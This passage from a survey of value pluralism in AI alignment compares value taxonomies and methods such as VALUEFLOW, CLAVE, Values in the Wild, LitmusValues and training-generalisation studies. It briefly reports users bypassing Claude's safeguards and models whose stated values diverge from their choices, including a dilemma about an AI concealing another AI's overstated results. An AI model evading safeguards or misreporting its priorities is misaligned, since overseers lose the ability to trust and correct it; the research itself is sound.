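Fixed lists make projects easier to compare. In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a 2024 talk for FAR.AI, Carnegie Mellon philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many pluralistic projects have no basis in theories of pluralism, so nobody can say which of them works better. Kasirzadeh suggests starting from theories such as Schwartz's or moral foundations theory. If researchers built one moral graph in the United States and another in Nigeria, and the two had no cards in common, the researchers couldn't tell whether the participants held different values or the interviews had gone differently. With a shared questionnaire, both groups would at least answer questions about the same things.

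New cards also lack the kind of evidence that psychologists have gathered on which of Schwartz's values conflict. Kaleido does label which considerations support an action and which oppose it. If those labels are right, they may be more useful for answering a single question than Schwartz's general circle of values.

Short lists are easy to audit. Anyone can read VISPA's 31 values in a minute and object to "toxicity", but hardly anyone will read ValuePrism's 21,600 wordings. Klingefjord and colleagues say their graph is auditable too, because each card can be traced to the people who expressed it. That is convincing for 85 cards, but those cards came from only three questions, and collecting them took 500 people a median of 15 minutes each, or roughly 125 hours in total. A graph covering everything people ask a chatbot would take far more time to build and be much harder to inspect.

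A developer could combine the approaches by writing specific values for each question and then sorting them into Schwartz's categories. The answer would keep the detail of the specific values, and the categories would let the developer compare them. Any value that fit none of the categories would reveal a gap in the list.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group that developed the moral graph, moves further from plain lists. Edelman and colleagues criticise values written as plain text because this format doesn't specify what a value is or how it relates to others, and a political slogan can pass for one. The same criticism applies to ValuePrism's short phrases. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record why something matters to a person, for example that she values honesty because it makes trust possible.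 An assistant using such a model might find out, when asked about health, that the user wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. They count the attention lists on values cards as an early example, but concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

### Who decides what goes in

Choosing between a fixed list and an open one doesn't settle who has the right to decide its contents. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, a paper with the same title as Kasirzadeh's talk, examines this question using a framework called COMAL, which stands for criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. It argues that even projects that consult the public can fall short of democratic legitimacy. The table applies the five headings to three of the designs.

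| Question | VISPA's pool | ValuePrism and Kaleido | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria: what counts as a value? | Any entry the researchers took from existing work | Values, rights and duties, as a prompt defines them | What a person attends to in a choice, beyond practical needs |
| Origin: whose values are they? | Those in earlier theories and studies | Those GPT-4 wrote | Those of 500 Americans |
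| Measurement: how does the system detect them? | Relevance score from an inference model | Relevance score learned from GPT-4's lists | Interview by GPT-4 |
| Aggregation: how does it combine them? | Top six, merged or averaged | Relevant entries, with near-duplicates removed | Majority judgements of which value is wiser, then PageRank |
| Legitimacy: who approved these choices? | The researchers | The researchers, with Americans checking the entries | The researchers, with participants judging the result |

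Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates choices about what values are and how to measure them from the question of who has legitimate authority to make those choices. Of the three designs, the moral graph gives the public the largest role, but its participants did not choose the definition of a value, the three questions or the interviewer. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, OpenAI funded the trial, and Lowe did most of his work on it while employed there. A company whose models the graph might guide therefore helped design the process, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

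Participants also had to accept that one value can be wiser than another. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes this kind of ordering, arguing that some conflicts between values can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. The moral graph partly allows for such conflicts by leaving some pairs of values unlinked. But the model still gets an order of priority when PageRank picks the winning value for a context, even between values that nobody compared directly.

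A model can give varied answers even when the people it affects have no control over the categories behind them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls this variety outcome pluralism. It reserves "procedural pluralism" for cases where people also have authority over how a project frames the problem, chooses its categories, evaluates the results and handles appeals. VISPA and Kaleido aim only for varied answers. The moral graph goes a little further by having participants write the cards and judge their order, but they can't change the questions or appeal the ranking.

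Kasirzadeh holds that no single way of implementing pluralism is correct, and proposes that each project publish a "value card" documenting its choices. Anyone using ValuePrism as a benchmark would learn from its card that GPT-4 wrote the reference values and that only Americans took part in the study of whose perspectives were missing from the dataset. These cards would describe whole projects, unlike the moral graph's values cards, which each describe one person's value.

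## Linking four theories through shared reference points

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one theory, merge several by hand or generate new values for every question can keep each theory whole and record where the theories overlap. VALUEFLOW, by Kim and colleagues, does this by training a model to place texts labelled with Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, Ross's duties and human rights in one embedding space, HIVES. Texts about benevolence, for instance, should land near texts about Ross's duty of beneficence, although the two remain separate entries.

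### An earlier pool of concepts

The method for linking the theories comes from *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024), which presents software that judges which values a model's answer expresses. It aims to recognise a value however it is worded. One answer in its data tells a user how to break into a house, and another explains how to keep a hostage trapped. The two texts have a similarity of only 0.4, but both fit the description "providing steps to commit illegal activities", which is an example of a value concept.

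To build a pool of concepts, Yao and colleagues grouped similar labelled answers, had a large language model extract concepts from each group, and merged the near-identical ones. For each new answer, the large model extracts concepts and the system looks up the closest ones in the pool. A small model trained on the pool then judges whether the answer supports a given value. With the concepts, accuracy on Schwartz's values for texts the researchers had deliberately altered rose from 58.8 to 82.1 per cent for a small Llama model and from 70.9 to 75.1 per cent for a small Mistral model.

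CLAVE has a separate set of concepts for each value, so a concept can't link two values. Kim and colleagues pooled the texts from all four theories before looking for groups.

### Seven models vote on where a text belongs

They first arranged each theory as a tree, with broad categories that branch into narrower ones.

| Theory | Levels of the tree | Example of a path |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | 4 groups, 12 values, 13 narrower values | Self-transcendence, benevolence, caring |
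| Moral foundations | 6 foundations, 26 virtues | Care, compassion |
| Ross's duties | 7 duties | Beneficence |
| Human rights | 3 generations, 7 domains, 30 rights | Second generation, social rights, right to health |

The rights tree fills two gaps in VISPA's pool, health and privacy.

The texts come from six existing datasets, including ValuePrism and the arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues labelled. One example, from Kim and colleagues' conference slides, is "Stealing bread to save a starving child." Seven language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each assign the text to one of Schwartz's four groups. If at least five agree, or if the leading group is two votes ahead, the text goes into that group, and the models vote again on the values inside it. The bread text might go to self-transcendence, then benevolence, then caring.

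When the vote is closer, the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option. If most choose neutral, the text goes no further down the tree. People settle whatever is still undecided. The models also vote on whether the text supports the value, opposes it or has nothing to do with it, and the result is the median vote.

Under the two-vote rule, one of the six moral foundations can win with only three of the seven votes if the other four models each choose a different foundation. The people who settle the undecided cases can see the vote counts, which may influence them. A vote can also produce only one path. The bread text supports caring, but its path doesn't record that the theft it describes conflicts with conformity to rules.

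### From texts to 274 anchors

Each text now has a place in one theory, but nothing yet connects the theories. Kim and colleagues computed an embedding for every text and sorted the texts into about 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. For each cluster, they used GPT-4.1 to write one neutral sentence about what five to ten central texts had in common. They then dropped clusters with too few texts, merged near-duplicate sentences and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. The remaining 274 sentences are the cross-theory anchors.

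Most of the published anchors describe situations, such as "Accessing private messages without permission" or "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions". Several theories can apply to the same situation, so it can serve as a shared reference point.

Some clusters group texts that are worded alike but differ morally. The texts under the anchor "Sacrificing someone to save others" include dying to save children from a burning church and sacrificing teammates to win a game. The first person gives up their own life, while the second sacrifices other people and saves nobody. Ross's duty not to harm others would count against the second act but hardly against the first.

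A companion list has 407 plain-language entries (142 values, 107 rights and 158 duties), which Kaleido generated and people edited. It includes "Right to a dignified death" and "Duty to respect parents".

### Two rounds of training

HIVES starts from a small existing embedding model. The first round of training has 450,000 steps and arranges the texts within each theory. For a text i and a partner j that should be close to it, the loss is

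loss = −log( exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₐ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two texts divided by 0.1, and the sum runs over every other text a in the batch, including j. Suppose the bread text has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.5 and 0.2 to two unrelated texts. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵ + e²), or 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. If the similarity were 0.5 for the partner and 0.8 for the first unrelated text, the loss would be 3.05. Training lowers the loss, so it pulls partners together and pushes other texts away.

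Two texts are partners at a level of the tree if they share a path down to that level and both support, or both oppose, the value. Another text that supports caring is a partner of the bread text at all three levels, one that supports dependability is a partner at two, and one that supports universalism is a partner at only one. The full term, L_hier, averages the loss over partners, texts and levels, so that the distances between texts reflect the tree.

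The second round has 50,000 steps and adds two terms of the same form:

L = L_hier + 0.5 × L_ind + 1.0 × L_theory

Each new term pairs the text only with its own anchor, and the sum runs over all the anchors. L_theory seems to use the 274 cross-theory anchors, and L_ind the plain-language entries.

This round gives the bread text a position in a second theory. In the slides, its anchor is "Helping others", which Kim and colleagues link to Schwartz's benevolence, the moral foundation of care, Ross's beneficence and a right to aid. A text about taking soup to a sick neighbour, labelled as care in the moral foundations data, could have the same anchor. Training moves both texts toward that anchor, so the bread text ends up near care even though nobody voted on its place among the moral foundations.

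The published examples also include the anchor "Stealing food to help a hungry individual", which fits the bread text better than "Helping others" because it mentions the theft.

### How well the space separates values

Kim and colleagues compared HIVES with the embedding model they started from and with an earlier model designed to embed values. HIVES improved on both by over 20 per cent in ranking accuracy and over 50 per cent in similarity correlation.

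Ranking accuracy measures whether texts are in the right order of closeness. For a text that supports caring, the closest text should be another that supports caring. The next closest should be, in order, one that opposes caring, one about dependability, one about another value in the same group, and one from a different group. Similarity correlation compares the cosine similarity of two texts with a score, which is the number of levels they share plus half a point if they have the same direction. Two texts that support caring score 3.5, while a text that supports caring and one that supports dependability score 2.5.

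These gains are real but unsurprising, because both measures use the kind of labels that HIVES learned from. The ranking also oddly puts a text about refusing to care for a sick father in second place, closer to caring than a text about being a dependable friend, even though the training loss pushes texts with opposite directions apart.

The third measure is how separate the values are. Each value's vector is the average embedding of supporting texts minus the average embedding of opposing texts. A pair of vectors scores 1 minus the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so vectors at right angles get the highest score, 1. HIVES separated both Schwartz's values and the moral foundations better than the baselines did. It also formed a few sensible clusters, such as fairness, justice and reciprocity.

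Schwartz's theory, though, treats values as related. Power and universalism oppose each other on his circle, so their vectors should point in roughly opposite directions, which this measure would count as a fault. The tree also misses relationships on the circle. Self-direction and universalism are neighbours there but belong to different groups, so L_hier treats them as no closer than power and universalism. HIVES keeps the hierarchy in Schwartz's theory, but nothing in its training preserves the circle, which shows which values conflict.

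The value-separation scores also compare values only within a theory. The main evidence for links between theories is a set of similarity maps, where care is close to beneficence, and authority is close to conformity and security. These links are plausible, and authority's link to conformity and security resembles what Feldman found in people.

### Measuring how strongly a text expresses a value

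VALUEFLOW also includes a database of value intensity, because asking a model for a score proved unreliable. Kim and colleagues asked five models to rate, from −10 to 10, how strongly "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" supports benevolence, and got −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10.

They therefore had models compare texts two at a time and say which supports the value more. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to turn rankings into scores, assumes that text 1 beats text 2 with probability

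exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))

where θ is the hidden intensity of each text. A text whose θ is 1 higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for the intensities that best explained all the comparisons and rescaled them to run from −10 to 10. The result covers 32 values with 10,000 texts each. To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five texts from the database and repeats this three times with different texts.

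With ranking, models disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes a value 29 per cent of the time, down from 48 per cent without it. When people judged which of two texts better expressed a value, they agreed with the database 85.3 per cent of the time.

### Visible overlap is still overlap

The anchors partly solve the overlap problem. A developer who adds Ross's duties to Schwartz's values can see that beneficence lies close to benevolence and decide whether both are necessary. This gives a better warning of overlap than VISPA's table of similar descriptions, because HIVES draws on thousands of texts.

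But values linked to the same anchor may support opposite actions. For "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions", care may favour the lie, while Ross's duty of fidelity, which includes honesty, opposes it. L_theory pulls texts on both sides toward the same anchor, because an anchor doesn't record whether a value supports or opposes the action. Two values that share many anchors could therefore be duplicates or conflict with each other.

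The intensity database also gives overlapping values, such as benevolence, care and beneficence, separate scales, each with its own 10,000 texts. Someone who works with Ross's duties can therefore look up beneficence without learning Schwartz's terms. However, a developer who adds up scores across the four theories counts helpfulness several times. VALUEFLOW has no step to correct for this, although HIVES would supply the information needed.

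### Profiles of groups

Kim and colleagues used the space and the database together to describe 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the groups' answers. They built each profile from 5 per cent of the data.

Suppose 70 per cent of a group say the government should do more for the poor and 30 per cent say it shouldn't. If the first answer scores 6 for universalism and the second −4, the group's expected intensity is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3. The system then multiplies this by the answers' average closeness to universalism in HIVES, where closeness is 1 minus distance. If the average closeness is 0.5, the question contributes 1.5 to the group's score for universalism. The same answers might have an intensity of 3 for hedonism, but with a closeness of 0.1 they would contribute only 0.3. The system averages the contributions over all the questions to produce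 the group's profile.

The weighting resembles VISPA's selection step, but it reduces the influence of distant values instead of excluding them. An unreliable score for an irrelevant value therefore has little effect on the result.

Models then predicted each group's most common answer to survey questions. The table shows the percentage they got right when the prompt contained only the group's name or a profile.

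| Model | Group's name only | Profile of Ross's duties | Profile of Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.5 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| Phi-4 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 57.5 | 59.4 | 58.2 |

Average gains ranged from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The largest gain for a single attribute was for religious groups, where Schwartz's values raised Phi-4's accuracy from 44.5 to 58.9 per cent. For some attributes, such as region with GLM-4, the profiles made predictions slightly worse. *Modular Pluralism* averaged only 39 to 48 per cent, below the prompt with just the group's name.

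A profile contains information from the group's own answers that the group's name alone does not, so it was likely to improve predictions somewhat whichever list of values it used. Seven duties predicted opinions about as well as Schwartz's values did, which suggests that the two lists capture much of the same information for this task. The comparison used one theory at a time, so it does not show whether combining the lists would improve predictions further.

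### Asking for several values at once

A pool is more useful if a model can express several of its values in one answer. Kim and colleagues tested whether models can do this by prompting them with profiles such as "strongly values pleasure" and "weakly rejects independence", then measuring the answers against the database.

When a prompt combined two similar values, their effects roughly added up. If it asked for one strongly and the other weakly, the answer moved in about that proportion. Opposed values traded off, and one usually dominated. For example, when the prompt told models to reject both conformity and hedonism strongly, one fell sharply while the other barely moved or rose a little.

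When a prompt specified five values, the one it asked for most strongly dominated the answer. In a published example about whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury, the prompt strongly favours pleasure, weakly favours success and power, weakly rejects independence and strongly rejects novelty. All six published answers are to keep the money, largely for the pleasure the luxury will bring. Negative requests mostly moved a value toward neutral instead of reversing it. A strong request for universalism could lower conformity even when the prompt also asked for some conformity.

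The researchers also checked whether asking for two related values could replace asking for a third.

| Values in the prompt | Value measured | Score when favouring the two | Score when favouring it directly | Score when rejecting the two | Score when rejecting it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, dependability | Benevolence | 6.7 | 6.5 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| Rules, interpersonal conformity | Conformity | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 4.7 |
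| Power, security | Face | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Conformity, benevolence | Humility | 5.9 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

In the first two rows, the narrower values work at least as well as the broad one, so a pool that stores only the narrow values might lose little. Conformity is the clearest case, since models told to reject it still scored 4.7 in its favour, but scored −1.7 when told to reject its two parts. The third row is harder to interpret because an intensity score can't show whether the advice was the same. Asking for power and security together produced as much "face" as asking for face directly, but someone protecting their reputation may give different advice from someone who wants power and safety.

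Models were also much easier to steer toward a value than away from one. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly reduced their benevolence even when told to reject it strongly, and Claude sometimes declined to play the role. Such models may therefore not give a developer the perspective of someone who cares little about others. All ten models tested are older, so newer ones may respond differently.

More recent work also favours using few values at a time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from a person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. For each query, they score each of the nineteen values by multiplying its importance to the person by its relevance to the query, and keep the two values with the highest scores. If personal security has an importance of 1.2 and a relevance of 0.5, it scores 0.6 and ranks below a fully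 relevant value with an importance of 0.8. Prompts based on these two values matched people's priorities better than prompts containing the whole profile.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried steering with value directions and found that using more than two tended to weaken each one and could make the text less coherent. They attribute the limit partly to the number of layers in their models, so it may not hold for larger models. VISPA avoids the problem by writing a separate comment for each value, but the model that combines the comments must then resolve any conflicts between them. Researchers still understand little about how several values interact in a single answer. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), for instance, studies conflicts between pairs of values and leaves conflicts among more than two for later work.

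### Buddhism and three more languages

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that most value datasets are in English and reflect Western ideas. To extend the database to Arabic, Chinese and Korean, they sampled 10,000 web documents in each language and had a language model extract passages that express values, continuing until they had 10,000 passages per language. They then built the intensity scores as before, but without human corrections. In tests on benevolence, power and achievement, three models moved in the requested direction in all three languages.

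This covers more languages but adds no values to the list, because a model sorted every passage under one of Schwartz's nineteen values. A Korean text about filial piety would have to go under conformity, tradition or benevolence. The test therefore can't reveal a value that Korean speakers hold but Schwartz's list lacks.

The Buddhist extension does add new values. The researchers collected posts from Reddit's Buddhism forum and extracted candidates such as mindfulness, non-attachment, karma, impermanence and freedom from suffering. They removed duplicates and refined the list with the help of a language model, then built a database from it. Several models again shifted in the requested direction.

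The procedure takes few resources, and it starts from what people write instead of from an existing questionnaire. The choice of forum limits what the procedure can represent, since people who discuss Buddhism on Reddit may differ a great deal from villagers in Thailand who grew up with it. Impermanence is a belief about the world, so it isn't a value in Schwartz's sense, although it can be a reason for holding one. The steering results show that models can write more or less in the style of a value, but not that Buddhists would recognise the result.

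The published extension adds Buddhist values to the intensity database but doesn't link them to the other theories through anchors. Non-attachment could be close to rejecting power and hedonism, and freedom from suffering could be close to care. To find out, a developer would have to cluster the Buddhist texts together with the rest and retrain HIVES. New traditions can still be added to the pool, but each would need the same clustering and retraining before developers could see its overlap with the others.

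## Taxonomies derived from what models write and how they train

The theories that VALUEFLOW links all describe people or their obligations. Some researchers object that a list made for people is a poor fit for a language model. Few people would name logical coherence as a guiding principle in their lives, but it matters in many tasks people give an assistant. A score for hedonism may mean little for a system that has no known pleasures. On this view, a pool of values for AI should come from evidence about AI systems, such as the values their answers express or how training on one value changes others.

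### Five factors from model text

Lexical studies of people look for values in the words people use. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to text written by models. The researchers combined four existing collections of model output and used software to break most of the text into short statements that reflect a value, such as advice to take a demanding course for the sake of one's career. Kaleido, the model trained on ValuePrism, named the values behind these statements. This yielded 1,183 different values. When two meant nearly the same thing, the researchers kept the more frequent one, which left 123.

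To find out which of these values go together, the researchers needed respondents that differed from one another. They ran 33 models under 21 prompts each, one neutral and 20 that told the model to hold a particular value, and treated the 693 combinations as respondents. Each respondent answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value, and software scored the answers on all 123 values. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few dimensions along which many scores rise and fall together. They kept five factors and dropped the values that didn't clearly fit them.

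| Factor | Strongest values | Number of values | Strongest correlation with one of Schwartz's ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | Benevolence, 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | Security, −0.78 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | Security, 0.62 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | Achievement, 0.66 |
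| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 4 | Universalism, 0.47 |

The contrast between risk-taking and rule-following resembles Schwartz's contrast between openness to change and conservation, and only rationality has no close counterpart among his ten values. Ye and colleagues read this gap as a difference between models and people. But it may be an omission in Schwartz's list, because Kiesel and colleagues had to add logic and objectivity to his values to label arguments from websites that people use.

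The prompts may also explain some of the resemblance, because they were based on Schwartz's values. A model told to value power will probably also change how strongly it expresses other values it associates with powerful people. The correlations would then partly reflect how models imagine people with Schwartz's priorities. Ye and colleagues reply that prompting a model to favour one value doesn't determine how the values correlate.

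They compared the five factors with Schwartz's values in three ways.

| Test | Schwartz's ten | Schwartz's four groups | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the models' scores (CFI, higher is better) | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Error in that fit (RMSEA, lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Predicting which of two models is safer | 74% | 81% | 87% |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | −1.40 | – | −1.26 |
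| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | 2.13 | – | 2.16 |

The five factors score better on most rows, but none of the results is decisive. Psychologists usually want a CFI of at least 0.90, so all three structures fit badly. The five factors also had an advantage because they came from the same kind of data as the test, whereas the researchers assigned the values to Schwartz's categories by comparing embeddings. The safety predictions varied by 9 to 16 points around their averages, so the five factors' six-point lead over Schwartz's four groups is inconclusive.

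For the training test, Ye and colleagues adapted BaseAlign, the method from *Value FULCRA*, and set each list's target from people's preferences between answers. Harmlessness rose by 0.14, but changing the evaluator, the target and some settings had already improved the result for Schwartz's own values by 0.12. The target for the new list set self-competence to its maximum, although self-competence counted more heavily against safety than any other factor in the prediction test. The answers people prefer may therefore express a value associated with less safe models.

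To check coverage, the researchers looked for the 123 values in 512 real conversations, chosen from types likely to involve values. Every conversation matched at least six of the 123, while Schwartz's ten values covered 93 per cent of the conversations. The comparison is weak evidence about which list is better, because a list of 123 will almost always match more than a list of ten. The average conversation matched 47.6 values, so the software seems to find values very easily.

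The five factors would make a poor pool on their own. Social responsibility, for example, includes both honesty and cultural preservation, so a model asked to answer from it could argue for almost any decent position. The longer list is more useful, though it comes only from English text.

### 3,307 values from a week of conversations

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied real conversations instead of test questions. They started with 700,000 that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. Software removed those that mainly called for facts, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in Claude's replies, using one to four words for each.

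They counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply. Suppose a user complains that their job isn't what they were hired for. If Claude suggests ways to reshape the role, the value is "personal agency". If it suggests using the situation to learn new skills, the value is "professional growth". This definition is much looser than Schwartz's. In one demonstration on public data, a user asks for a shorter title for an artificial dessert in an online shop, and the reply is labeled with helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

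Huang and colleagues found 3,307 values. They grouped them by embedding similarity into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and edited the names and descriptions by hand.

| Top-level group | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, good use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Sound reasoning, accuracy, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
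| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethical treatment, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, autonomy |

Practical and epistemic values make up more than half of the mentions, which is fair evidence that lists made for people emphasize the wrong values for an assistant. Huang and colleagues' list still includes human values. They think it has some equivalent for every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists, and it also includes filial piety.

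The values vary greatly with the task. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" are unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. Autonomy appears as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "learner autonomy" in teaching and "team autonomy" at work. This variation supports Liscio and colleagues' case for defining values within a context.

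Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness vary least between tasks. Huang and colleagues point out that such values come closest to Schwartz's idea of a value, since they hold across situations. But they would add little to a pool meant to represent different perspectives. For example, an argument for thoroughness wouldn't help the woman deciding whether to tell her sister about a genetic test result.

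Three quarters of the values each occur less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Some of these rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", helped Anthropic find conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards, and a developer who copied the whole list would copy them too.

Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values in 98.8 per cent of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations. Claude also judged its own replies, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness in them. A harder problem is deciding whose value a reply expresses. If a user requests a prayer, "religious devotion" can count as an AI value even though Claude only wrote what the user wanted. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in about 20 per cent of cases, so the list partly reflects what users themselves valued or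 asked for.

A long list of values can be useful for testing models even if it has many near-duplicates, because a duplicate only wastes a few queries, whereas a missing value can leave a conflict undetected. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values from such a list and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, which sets "task adherence" against "business optimization", the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

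### Sixteen categories from developers' documents

A developer could also start from what AI companies want their models to value. Chiu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), using Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They condensed the principles in both into sixteen categories, called LitmusValues: equal treatment, freedom, protection, truthfulness, respect, care, justice, professionalism, cooperation, privacy, adaptability, wisdom, communication, learning, creativity and sustainability.

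Some principles are only loosely related to the categories they are linked to. A rule about formatting text with Markdown and LaTeX, for instance, counts toward truthfulness and equal treatment. The categories also overlap, since the definitions of equal treatment and justice both centre on treating people fairly. Tradition, loyalty and pleasure have no category.

Chiu and colleagues used the categories to rank the values that models prioritise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote dilemmas with two possible actions, each supported by different values, and the researchers tested models on 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another has overstated the results of an experimental medicine. Reporting this serves truthfulness, while keeping quiet protects sick children who would die without the medicine. When a model chooses an action, the values supporting it gain points and the values supporting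 the other action lose them, as in chess ratings.

The resulting rankings differed sharply from those the models gave when asked directly. Privacy ranked 14th of 16 values in the direct answers of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but first in their choices. Across all sixteen values, the rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Asking a model to list its values is therefore a poor way to build a taxonomy, and Ye and colleagues were right to score answers to practical questions instead.

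The dilemmas also let researchers compare values by their consequences. Actions associated with care were 1.98 times as likely as other actions to violate someone's privacy, and those associated with protection were 1.88 times as likely. The two values look alike by this measure, as their definitions would suggest. Claude wrote the dilemmas and labelled both the values and the risks, so some of these links may only reflect how it writes dilemmas. That can't be the whole explanation, because models that ranked care higher also tended to do worse on HarmBench, a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests.

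### Training on one value and measuring the rest

LitmusValues groups principles by their meaning, and *Values in the Wild* groups values by the similarity of their descriptions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such groupings match the effects of training a model. If training on one value reliably raises another, the two overlap in a way that matters to developers, however different their definitions look.

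The researchers started from 211 statements that another team had extracted from the 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution. A language model cut these to 106 by removing statements that were vague, that a single exchange couldn't test, or whose opposite a model would refuse to write. The researchers then removed seven more and merged duplicates by hand, leaving 66. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and keeping quiet about one's own political opinions. They are much narrower than Schwartz's values, and many are closer to norms for an assistant.

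Liu and colleagues trained four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Each value had 4,000 pairs of answers for DPO and 5,000 examples for SFT. Existing preference data contained enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values, so the main comparison covers how training on each of those 49 affected all 66. This produced eight tables of effects, one for each combination of model and method.

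To measure the effects, they wrote scenarios in which two of the values favour different replies, and kept 11,188 of them. In one, a gardener expecting the first frost has no time to check local advice and demands a yes or no on whether to prune some roses. Giving a clear answer would mean saying yes or no, while acknowledging uncertainty would mean explaining what the answer depends on. A language model scores how well each reply follows a value. The tested model's adherence to that value is its average score, from 0 to 1, across all scenarios involving the value.

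The effect score compares adherence before training (a) with adherence after it (a′):

effect = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises

effect = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

Suppose a model's adherence to the value "acknowledging uncertainty" is 0.60, and a developer then trains the model to avoid a preachy tone. If adherence rises to 0.70, the model has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40, so the effect is 0.25. If it falls to 0.45, the model has lost 0.15 of its original 0.60, so the effect is −0.25. An effect of 1 means the model now always follows the value, and −1 means it never does.

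The second formula keeps large falls from distorting the results. An earlier version of the score used the first formula for both cases, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 would score −4.5 instead of −0.5, and a handful of such falls could outweigh everything else.

Training changed the targeted values as intended, with average effects between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight set-ups, but it also changed many other values. When Qwen-3-8B was trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the target and 0.18, up or down, on other values. The worst side effect was −0.79, a loss of about four fifths of the model's adherence to an untargeted value.

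### Predicting side effects before training

To help developers anticipate such side effects, Liu and colleagues compared each pair of values using several measures of similarity and checked whether more similar values had more positive effects on each other.

Comparisons between embeddings of the descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the training effects. Zheng and colleagues used this kind of comparison as evidence that VISPA's 31 values are diverse.

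Comparing activations worked much better. For each value, the model wrote answers that followed it and answers that opposed it. The researchers averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the opposing average from the following one. The result is a value direction, the same kind that VISPA uses for steering. A related method estimates the direction in which training would push the activations. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45.

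The embeddings are only part of the problem, because predictions improved substantially when Liu and colleagues used the same embedding model on the example answers instead of the descriptions. A one-line definition seems to leave out too much of what following a value involves.

Even 0.45 is only a moderate correlation. The similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may raise tact by a different amount than training on tact raises honesty, so the researchers estimate that no measure of similarity could score above about 0.89. The best methods reached roughly half of that. A developer could use them to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still have to run the tests.

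The effects themselves were fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the eight tables. Tables from models trained with the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, but tables from different methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same model. Whether two values overlap in training therefore depends more on the training method than on which of these four models the developer uses.

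Some of the agreement may also come from using one model, Qwen-3.6-27B, to write the SFT examples, label the preference pairs, write the scenarios and score the replies. If its standard for what sounds preachy is unusual, all eight tables will reflect that standard.

### ValueMap and its four groups

Liu and colleagues then used value directions to build a taxonomy, ValueMap. They treated each of the 266 clusters from *Values in the Wild* as one value and found its direction in Olmo-3.1-32B, a model they had not used in the training experiments. To make the groups as tight as possible, they used the k-medoids algorithm to select four of the values as centres and assign every other value to the nearest centre.

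| Group | What its values support |
|---|---|
| Attunement | Healthy relationships and users' emotional growth |
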